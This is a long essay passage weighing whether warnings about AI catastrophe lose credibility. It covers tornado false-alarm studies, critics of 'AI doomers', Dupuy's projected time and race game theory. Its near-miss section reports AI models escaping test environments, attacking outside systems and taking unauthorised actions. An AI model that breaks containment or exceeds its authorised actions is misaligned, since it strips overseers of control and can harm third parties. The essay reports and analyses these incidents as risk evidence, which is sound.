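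A reader of the parable distinguished between estimating a risk and raising an alarm. One boy might say every day that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf coming that evening. Another might shout that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5 per cent, and people would learn to ignore him as they ignore car alarms. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction is closer to the daily estimate. It described a continuing risk that deserved priority, without raising an alarm about any particular model, so a harmless new model does little to discredit it.

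### What tornado warnings show

The best evidence on whether people lose patience with unfulfilled warnings comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. False alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more or less readily.

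Casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard the warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a storm. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but a county's record did not predict how often its residents thought false alarms happened. This is odd, because people would have to notice false alarms to lose patience with them. Part of the explanation may be that respondents had very different ideas of what a false alarm was.

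In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find that false tornado warnings made people less likely to protect themselves. On average, respondents guessed that 39 per cent of warnings in their area were false, while the real figure for their counties averaged nearly 90 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where no warning had been followed by an observed tornado in five years. A county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether respondents had taken protective action, and those who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, respondents mainly reported relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during a warning.

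Whether people heed a warning may depend more on their trust in the forecasters than on the forecasters' actual record. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the weather service's warnings were inaccurate trusted it less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning.

These studies compare people who live in different places, and the places differ in more than their false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 per cent or higher, and decided how much to pay for protection. With accurate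 forecasts, about 28 per cent of warnings would be false. Some participants received exaggerated forecasts, which raised this to about 57 per cent. Those participants paid less for protection after a warning, but the stated probability affected their payments much more than the false alarms did.

Explaining false alarms also seems to help. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) concluded that one false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. Repeated false alarms can reduce that response.

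Overall, the research suggests that false alarms do some damage to credibility, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. It is hard to say whether the same is true of AI warnings. People in tornado country regularly see real tornadoes on the news, which reminds them why they put up with false alarms. Nobody has seen a warning of human extinction come true, so people might lose patience with those sooner. But a tornado warning makes people stop what they are doing and take shelter, while most AI warnings require nothing of ordinary people, so false ones cause them little inconvenience.

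Fear of losing credibility can keep people from giving warnings that might help. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people and found them reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. In one study, people were more willing to warn anonymously (5.25 on a seven-point scale) than under their own names (4.56). By the cost-loss rule, warnings about unlikely but large-scale risks are often worth giving.

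### The charge against people who warn about AI

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems that didn't end the world. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, thought such fears were typical of new technology. She said people had once seen everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world.

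James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. He thinks companies and commentators have learned that horror stories attract an audience, and he worries that exaggerated fear will lead to regulation that makes people poorer.

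One of Lewis's examples is much weaker than he suggests. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. Lewis counts this as wrong because Covid killed 7 million, but that is roughly the number of officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Lewis's list, like Schubert's, is also a selection of failures, so it can't show how often warnings fail.

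In January 2025 a writer who shares the fear of AI catastrophe checked Guo's examples. Victorian doctors had worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had feared overhead electric wires after a series of fatal accidents, but the writer found no sign that either group expected the world to end. The Large Hadron Collider is a closer parallel, because a man sued in 2008 to stop the particle accelerator, thinking it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. AI is a poor match for panics that experts tried to calm, because some of the most eminent scientists in the field are among those raising the alarm, though they may be mistaken.

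The writer then asked on X for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. None of the replies met that standard, though some were embarrassing. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. Someone also said that the protest group StopAI had made a similar claim about extinction and later removed it from its website, but the writer could not confirm this.

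This was a weak test, as the writer partly acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers disproportionately shared the writer's views. The writer reasonably refused to count a demand for regulation as a prediction of disaster, but the standard also favoured vagueness, because a prediction without a date couldn't fail. Yudkowsky, for example, had repeatedly declined to say when he expected superintelligence.

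The writer did accept a deadline, and thought it would be fair to say that the AI safety movement had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity emerged within ten years. Hinton allowed more time. In 2023 he predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that prediction false before 2043.

### David Sacks and the missing take-off

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. Models were also becoming more specialised, and open-source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per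 cent of the cost. He thought predictions of mass job losses were overhyped too, because AI systems could not set their own objectives and still needed people to prompt them and check their work.

Sacks admitted that the situation could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that leading technology companies can lose to a competitor that doesn't exist yet, as early search engines lost to Google. But the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, endorsed Sacks' statement in *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was pleased with OpenAI's new GPT-5, but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

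A catastrophe may fail to appear because people prevented it, because it isn't due yet, or because the person who predicted it misunderstood the danger. The person should lose much credibility only in the last case.

Prevention can't explain what Sacks observed, because California's law on frontier developers was not yet in force and no government was holding back the leading company to let the others keep up.

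Timing explains more of it. The take-off in "AI 2027" was more than sixteen months away, and its authors have since revised their dates. A close race in 2025 is also compatible with a later take-off. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At the ordinary pace of progress, customers will hardly notice the difference. But if the leader's AI speeds up its research tenfold, the company will make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in the three months before its rival reaches the same point. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic in late 2026, which is far smaller but a step in that direction.

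Sacks does have a good argument against one picture of the danger. Some older warnings imagined a single machine that would improve itself within days or weeks while the rest of the world barely changed. So far, progress has come from several large companies that have competed for years and spent enormous sums. OpenAI and Anthropic were still racing in September 2026. Anyone who was confident of that older picture should have lost some credibility.

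The more basic warning is that people won't be able to control AI much more capable than they are, whether or not one company wins. Sacks quotes the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" rather than a single dominant AI. But such a balance would protect people only if they could control the AI on their own side.

An AI can also be dangerous when it pursues an objective that people gave it by means they never wanted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that two OpenAI models had apparently escaped a closed test environment by July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

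### Being right about AI progress

Sacks called AGI itself overhyped. The writer Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened, giving many examples in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

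| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
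| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to score, so his sample isn't neutral, but many of the errors are large and most are in the same direction. Sacks has done better on jobs, and Todd agrees that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth.

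None of the forecasts Todd scored was about catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything, and a 20 per cent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. Their estimate of the overall risk is then 10 per cent. If the powerful AI arrives, that estimate rises to 20 per cent, but the arrival does not confirm the 20 per cent figure. People who agree about capabilities can also disagree completely about danger. Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, yet they are building the technology that Yudkowsky wants governments to ban.

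The warners still deserve some credit for seeing how quickly AI would improve. Many people dismissed them by arguing that AI would not be powerful enough to threaten anyone for a very long time, and that argument is now much weaker. Fast progress will also test the warners sooner. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, governments take no serious precautions and nothing terrible happens in the following decade, the warners can no longer say that the danger isn't due yet.

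### Whether people have stopped listening

A warning in September 2026 attracted far more attention than similar earlier ones, which would be surprising if Roose was right that people were starting to discount them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Lichtenberg, people viewed his post more than 100 million times within days. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about a million in February 2026. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the Democratic-aligned senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

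Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors, and suggests two other reasons for his large audience. Many Americans were already hostile to the industry. By September most opposed new data centres near their homes, often because they feared higher electricity bills. The other reason is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Nor does it show that his readers believed him, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had lost patience after three years of warnings without a catastrophe.

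### Warnings from companies with something to sell

Some critics distrust the warnings because of who gives them. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the companies can control what they have made. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them paused. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed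 in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of a plan. He thinks the executives probably just noticed that the story was effective and kept telling it. He also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, which suggests that frightening the public is normally bad for business. When Thomas Edison stirred up fear of alternating current in the 1880s by arranging public electrocutions of animals, it was his rival George Westinghouse's product, and Edison insisted that his own direct current was safe. AI companies may be an exception, because a dangerous AI sounds like a powerful one. But if their executives hoped to escape regulation, they have had limited success, since the new laws in California, New York and Illinois single out the largest developers.

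The suspicion is partly reasonable. A warning is good evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if the danger weren't real. An executive who profits from sounding alarmed might do so whether or not the danger is real, so listeners learn little from him. They can learn more from people who gave something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon, Leike and Sharma left well-paid jobs. These people could still be mistaken, and a public resignation also brings them attention.

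The employees' letter of July 2026 is harder to classify. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, who have as much to gain from hype as anyone. Yet they asked the government to help slow the work their companies depend on. An executive who asks for binding limits on his own company risks losing money if he gets them, which makes his warning more believable than one that comes with a promise of voluntary rules.

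## What projected time adds to warnings about AI

Dupuy's method needs a believable speaker, an audience that can adopt a future together, a catastrophe that people can recognise, and somebody to look back on it from a later date. He worked out these requirements mainly with nuclear war and climate change in mind, and has written very little about AI.

Dupuy comes closest to addressing warnings about AI in a 2022 essay on slow catastrophes, *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »* ("not with a bang but a long whimper"). The essay briefly discusses transhumanists, who want to use technology to free people from the limits of the human condition. According to Dupuy, they admit that the technologies they would rely on, synthetic biology, nanobiotechnology and AI, also carry the greatest risk of extinction. He cites two estimates of the chance of an apocalypse by the end of the century,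 20 per cent from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and 50 per cent from the astronomer Martin Rees. He doesn't say how anyone should warn about AI.

In a 2023 *Taipei Times* essay on AI, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek quoted Dupuy's claim that the engineer of tomorrow will be a sorcerer's apprentice by choice, not through negligence or ignorance. This describes AI developers fairly well, since they train a model first and then find out what it can do. The passage explains why people build things they can't control, but it doesn't address how to warn them. *Diabolical Diagramming* mentions that Žižek has examined enlightened doomsaying in a religious context, but he doesn't use it in this essay. Nobody seems to have published a sustained attempt to apply projected time to AI, so one has to work out from Dupuy's general writings what that would require.

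### A prophet whom everyone believes

In his 2020 essay, Dupuy contrasts the biblical prophet, whom everyone believes, with the Trojans Laocoön and Cassandra, whom a god condemned to go unheeded. A prophet has to work out how people will react to his words, and he can't do that if they are also reacting to somebody else's.

Nobody who warns about AI is in this position. Hinton and Bengio are eminent, but anyone who reads them can find the opposite view within minutes. The CSIS commentary calls the idea that AI threatens the human race "nonsense with no basis in fact". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a list of technological apocalypses that never came, though it accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments about AI risk and found nine lines of reasoning among optimists and six among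 pessimists on whether precaution is premature or overdue.

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risks from AI. Alfour devised a campaign for the organisation ControlAI to tell them about these risks.

People who do warn about AI also contradict one another. Amodei has described doom as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is close to Dupuy's complaint about the collapsologists. On Liron Shapira's podcast, Shapira and Harlan Stewart of MIRI objected that Amodei was attacking a straw man when he wrote about "inevitability".

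Rivals also change the forecast a prophet should make, because they weaken people's response to it. A prophet could allow for this if the rivals' message never changed, but rivals respond to the prophecy, and a more alarming one may provoke a more confident denial.

### A future that companies and governments adopt together

In the group version of Dupuy's method, members agree to treat the same future as fixed, so they don't need a prophet. Whether AI companies could do this depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement.

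In a simple example, two companies must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. If humanity survives, the outcome is worth 80 to each company if both stop and 50 if both race. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Both companies put the chance of survival at 99 per cent if both stop, 75 per cent if one races and 70 per cent if both race. A company's expected payoff is the value it gets if humanity survives multiplied by the chance of survival.

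| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 79 | 15 |
| Company races | 75 | 35 |

Each company does better by stopping if it expects its rival to stop, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. Both futures are therefore fixed points, and a shared belief about which one is coming can decide between them, so Dupuy's method suits this situation well. Fear of the catastrophe also helps to sustain the better future, like his watermark. If the companies came to think that racing alone carried a 15 per cent risk instead of 25, doing so would be worth 85 and they would no longer keep the agreement to stop.

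Fear does much less to end a race that has already begun. Suppose both companies believe that the risk is 60 per cent, whether one or both of them race. If one company races, racing is worth 20 to the other and stopping is worth 8, because a company that stops alone gives up the prize and still faces the danger. People can therefore accept that the danger is real and keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to AGI, opens with the 2023 statement about extinction, whose signatories included three of the people running that race.

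If the prize for racing alone is large enough, no shared image of the future will keep the companies from racing. If the prize were 120 instead of 100, racing alone would be worth 90, so a company that expected its rival to stop would race. The companies would then need a treaty with inspections and penalties, which could make breaking it unprofitable.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, notes that with perfect coordination, solving alignment would not be absolutely necessary, because countries and companies could avoid dangerous experiments everywhere. But humanity, he says, is "not a single mind but billions of them". A group that could already carry out Dupuy's plan would have solved most of the political problem. Dupuy could reply that the French planners didn't start with agreement either, and built it through long consultation. The joint American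 and Chinese delay in "AI 2040" could serve as a draft for such a consultation, but neither government has adopted it.

Žižek thought a global public debate was "inconceivable" because laboratories in China, India and Russia would keep working, perhaps in secret. Secret work would make an agreement hard to enforce, but it doesn't prevent a debate. He also suspected that the people calling for a pause in 2023 wanted a deal between governments and technology companies that would leave power where it was. Dupuy calls the group version of his method more democratic than the prophet's, but he lets representatives act for the group. A treaty drafted by two governments and a few companies would therefore fit the group version, and Žižek's suspicion would apply to it.

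Warnings about AI also reach investors, and Dupuy's 2022 essay gives a reason why fear may not restrain them. He takes it from the financier Peter Thiel, whom he describes as proceeding like an enlightened doomsayer. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if civilisation survives, and the chance of survival is 10 per cent. The share should be worth about $10 today, but investors who ignore the possible catastrophe will pay close to $100. Thiel thought something like this had inflated recent bubbles.

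Ignoring the catastrophe is sometimes reasonable. Someone choosing between shares in an AI company and a government bond can leave extinction out of the comparison, because both would be worthless if it happened. So an investor may fully believe in the danger and still buy the shares.

### A catastrophe that people would recognise

Noah's listeners would have recognized the flood when it came. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict an unmistakable event, the death of everyone on Earth. Other people fear a gradual loss of control, in which governments and companies hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take them back. The philosopher Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, also sees the danger as a change in what it means to be human rather than an explosion.

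Dupuy's 2022 essay is about catastrophes of this kind, with Easter Island as the example. According to the archaeologists he follows, rats that arrived with the first settlers ate the roots of the palms, and the forest disappeared. Without wood, the islanders could not build canoes to fish at sea, and they stopped carving their statues. But they survived, partly by eating the rats, and the archaeologists call this a success. Dupuy asks whether we want to live like that. He adds that people who adapt may lose the ability to see what has gone, and writes that Thomas Mann will seem an exotic author once there is no snow in the Alps.

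This is a serious problem for a prophet, who would have to mourn something that the people living through it may never notice. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* (Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal, 2024) illustrates the problem with an opening verse in which a son asks where the line is beyond which everything good ends, and his father tells him it is just behind them.

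A slow decline can also end suddenly. Dupuy borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor in thick fog, on a stretch of water that could be a pond, a lake or an ocean. The sizes of such waters follow what Mandelbrot called a fractal distribution, in which very large ones are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose every crossing takes at least a day and the share that take more than t days is 1/t², so a quarter take more than two days and 1 per cent take more than ten. A sailor who has seen no shore after ten days should then expect another ten days on average. After 100 days he should expect another 100, so his estimate of the time remaining is longest just before the shore appears.

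Dupuy thinks technological optimism grows in the same way, with each success making the next seem more certain. People who hear repeated warnings about AI and see one harmless model after another could reason like the sailor. If the danger has a fractal distribution, they would be right most of the time. But earlier harmless models are good evidence about the next one only if it resembles them, and unlike the sailor's boat, which never gets faster, each new AI model is more capable than the last.

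Declerck and Macraigne use the French thinker Gaston Berger's distinction between an event and a situation to think about a collapse with no clear date. A gradual loss of control is a situation, but a warner can still choose an event that would mark it. For example, she could predict that by 2035 no large bank will be able to process payments for a week with its AI systems switched off. People could test that, although a bank that failed the test would be only one sign of a much larger loss.

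### Someone left to look back

In projected time, Noah speaks from a moment after the flood. Dupuy (2020) adds in a note that an event becomes necessary only in retrospect, meaning that once it has happened, it becomes true that it was always going to happen. After human extinction, nobody would be left to look back and say that it was always going to happen.

Dupuy ties the truth of claims about necessity to the moment when somebody makes them, and nobody makes claims after extinction. One could answer that a fact doesn't need a witness, since if AI killed everyone in 2040, it would still be true in 2041 that it had. But that doesn't settle whether the extinction was necessary, which on Dupuy's account depends on somebody being there to make the claim. People can also only assess a prophecy of extinction before it comes true.

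Extinction would leave no one to look back on it. Anders's Noah gets round this by mourning in advance, and his method works as well for AI as for a flood in making people imagine their own extinction. Dupuy's version of 2020 avoids the difficulty altogether, because in the future it fixes, people escape and survivors look back and remember the danger.

### A weight too small to state

Dupuy wants the catastrophe to have a vanishingly small weight in the announced future, and refuses to call that weight a probability. People who warn about AI often publish probabilities, and the numbers are not small. Ord's estimate was one in ten. The French campaign group Pause IA ranks researchers by their estimates in its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*. In 2022, Dupuy cited Bostrom's 20 per cent and Rees's 50 per cent without objecting to the use of probabilities.

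The weight and the probability need not conflict if the weight describes the future that people should aim for and the probability describes the risk they face now. But a campaigner wouldn't need projected time to say that the risk is 15 per cent today and that governments should bring it close to zero.

A very faint warning can also stay correct only if people react to it very strongly. If the forecaster faces a 40 per cent risk when she announces none, an announcement of 1 per cent would be correct only if each point of announced risk lowered the real risk by 39 points, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example. Her audience would have to take almost every available precaution on hearing "1 per cent". Dupuy wants people to treat danger this way, as they would treat a tiger, but governments have not done so with AI, even after hearing much larger numbers.

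### Whether an honest advocate could use the method

An advocate who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone would be asserting something she thinks is probably false if she announced the catastrophe as Noah did. She could say privately that she meant "necessary" in Dupuy's sense and not "certain", but her listeners will not hear the difference. The lone prophet's method works best when listeners don't know about it, so an advocate who has promised to tell them what she believes can't use it.

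She would also probably be caught. Many people who warn about AI have given their probabilities of catastrophe in interviews and essays, so a journalist could compare the prophecy with the stated probability.

Some advocates want more candour. Alfour thinks warnings about AI are too soft, and complains that AI policy organisations worry too much about seeming respectable when the real problem is that people haven't been told about the danger. But someone who accepts his reason for speaking plainly can hardly justify making the danger sound more certain than she thinks it is.

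The group version is easier to reconcile with honesty. When friends agree to meet at eight, each says "we're meeting at eight" and plans the evening around it. Nobody is lying, although any of them could fail to turn up. Governments that had signed a treaty could likewise say that there will be no superintelligence before 2040. They would be stating a commitment, and everyone would know that the outcome depended on them.

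A campaigner outside the governments can't make that commitment for them. She can propose the treaty, as "AI 2040" proposes a delay, and label it a recommendation. If a journalist then asks how likely it is, she may have to say 5 per cent. Massé's planners needed an image of the future that people found credible, and her honest answer may make the treaty less credible and so help to keep the chance at 5 per cent. She can reduce this effect by also saying how likely a signed treaty would be to hold. If she thinks the chance is 80 per cent, a government that is willing to sign has a reason to go ahead.

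### The incidents of 2026 as near misses

Advocates can use near misses without accepting projected time or hiding what they believe. One example is the escape of OpenAI's models, which the company disclosed in July 2026. The models had attacked Hugging Face, which went to the police before then without knowing who was responsible. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

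Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million of its own records and found no other cases as serious.

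People immediately disagreed about what lesson to draw from the incidents. Soares called the OpenAI incident "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). In the same article, Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expected the incident to increase pressure for more rigorous testing and containment. Cassidy Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security experts drew ordinary operational lessons from the Anthropic cases. Chris O'Brien (2026) concluded in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the breakouts revealed flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

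O'Brien has a point, since the companies had set the models hacking tasks and removed some of their usual safeguards. But the faulty set-up that let Claude reach the internet doesn't explain why it then carried on. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security practices and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and it still took actions the testers had not authorised.

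A near miss is evidence that such events are more likely than people thought, but also that each one is less likely to be disastrous. Suppose someone had put the yearly chance of such a break-in at 2 per cent and the chance that a break-in would be disastrous at 10 per cent, making the yearly risk of disaster 0.2 per cent. After several break-ins that did little damage, they might change the figures to 90 per cent and 2 per cent. Each break-in now looks less dangerous, but the yearly risk of disaster has risen ninefold, to 1.8 per cent. People who notice only that the damage was small will wrongly conclude that the risk has fallen.

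Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before 1986. Because each shuttle landed safely, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. Then a seal failed on *Challenger* and seven people died. AI break-ins could become routine in the same way, especially if they happen often and companies treat each one as a fault in a particular test. Dupuy thought the superpowers survived because they kept the right distance from nuclear war, but nobody chose that distance, and nobody can choose the right distance from an AI catastrophe.

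So far, some evidence suggests that the incidents made the danger more credible. The Engagious focus groups found catastrophic risks plausible only after hearing about OpenAI's escaped model, and Anthropic changed its practices. These reactions came within weeks, so they can't show whether people will still be alarmed in five years.

A near miss can also frighten people only if somebody notices it. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search and found it only in August, so for seven months it had no effect on anyone's fear of AI. Regular searches and compulsory incident reports would therefore serve Dupuy's purpose better than any choice of tense in the warnings themselves.

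The AI incidents are also near misses for a serious cyberattack rather than for human extinction. Dupuy's daughter took the same flight a day before it crashed, so he could picture her death exactly. A model that breaks into a company's servers doesn't let people picture extinction in the same way. The incidents make it easier to believe that AI can escape control, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an escaped superintelligence would cause human extinction.

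### One warning in three wordings

Like the headline writers, El Louadi (2025) drops the "if" from Yudkowsky and Soares's title and adds a deadline. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he writes that their book and "AI 2027" both assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade.

With dates added so that people can check them, the three wordings might run as follows:

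- **Conditional warning:** "If anyone builds superintelligence by 2040 with methods like today's, it will have killed everyone by 2050."
- **Unconditional forecast:** "AI will have killed everyone by 2050."
- **Projected time, in Dupuy's later version:** "In 2050 people will be living under the treaty that stopped superintelligence, and will remember how nearly they signed it too late."

| What happens | Conditional warning | Unconditional forecast | Projected time |
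|---|---|---|---|
| Governments sign a treaty just in time and nobody builds it | Not tested | False | True |
| Someone builds it by 2040 with such methods and people survive | False | False | False |
| There is no treaty, but nobody manages to build it | Not tested | False | False |
| Someone builds it by 2040 with such methods and everyone is dead by 2050 | True | True | False |

The unconditional forecast is wrong if anyone is alive in 2050, while the conditional warning can't be proved wrong unless someone builds superintelligence. Most forecasters would instead give a probability of extinction by 2050, which is harder to refute. Suppose a reader thinks a forecast of 30 per cent and a forecast of 1 per cent are equally likely to be the better one. If people are alive in 2050, the reader should still give the 30 per cent forecast a 41 per cent chance of having been better.

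Noah's version of the warning would use the same words as the unconditional forecast, so a listener in 2026 could not tell which of the two she was hearing. Dupuy distinguishes them afterwards by saying that Noah's sentence was true when Noah said it and becomes false only when 2050 arrives with people still alive.

In Dupuy's later version, the speaker predicts rescue instead of doom, as the table shows. If people act in time, the speaker is proved right, as Jonah wanted to be. But a treaty in force in 2050 would not show that the danger was real, since people could also adopt one against an imaginary danger. Only the part of the prediction about how nearly people failed concerns the danger itself, and investigators would have to check it against failed tests and recorded escapes. No observation could test the further claim that the catastrophe was itself part of that future with a tiny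 weight.

The wording would also be easy to misquote. El Louadi's summary turned a conditional warning into a prediction of doom. Someone who shortened Dupuy's sentence in the same way would probably keep the treaty and leave out the narrow escape, and readers would conclude that governments had the problem under control.
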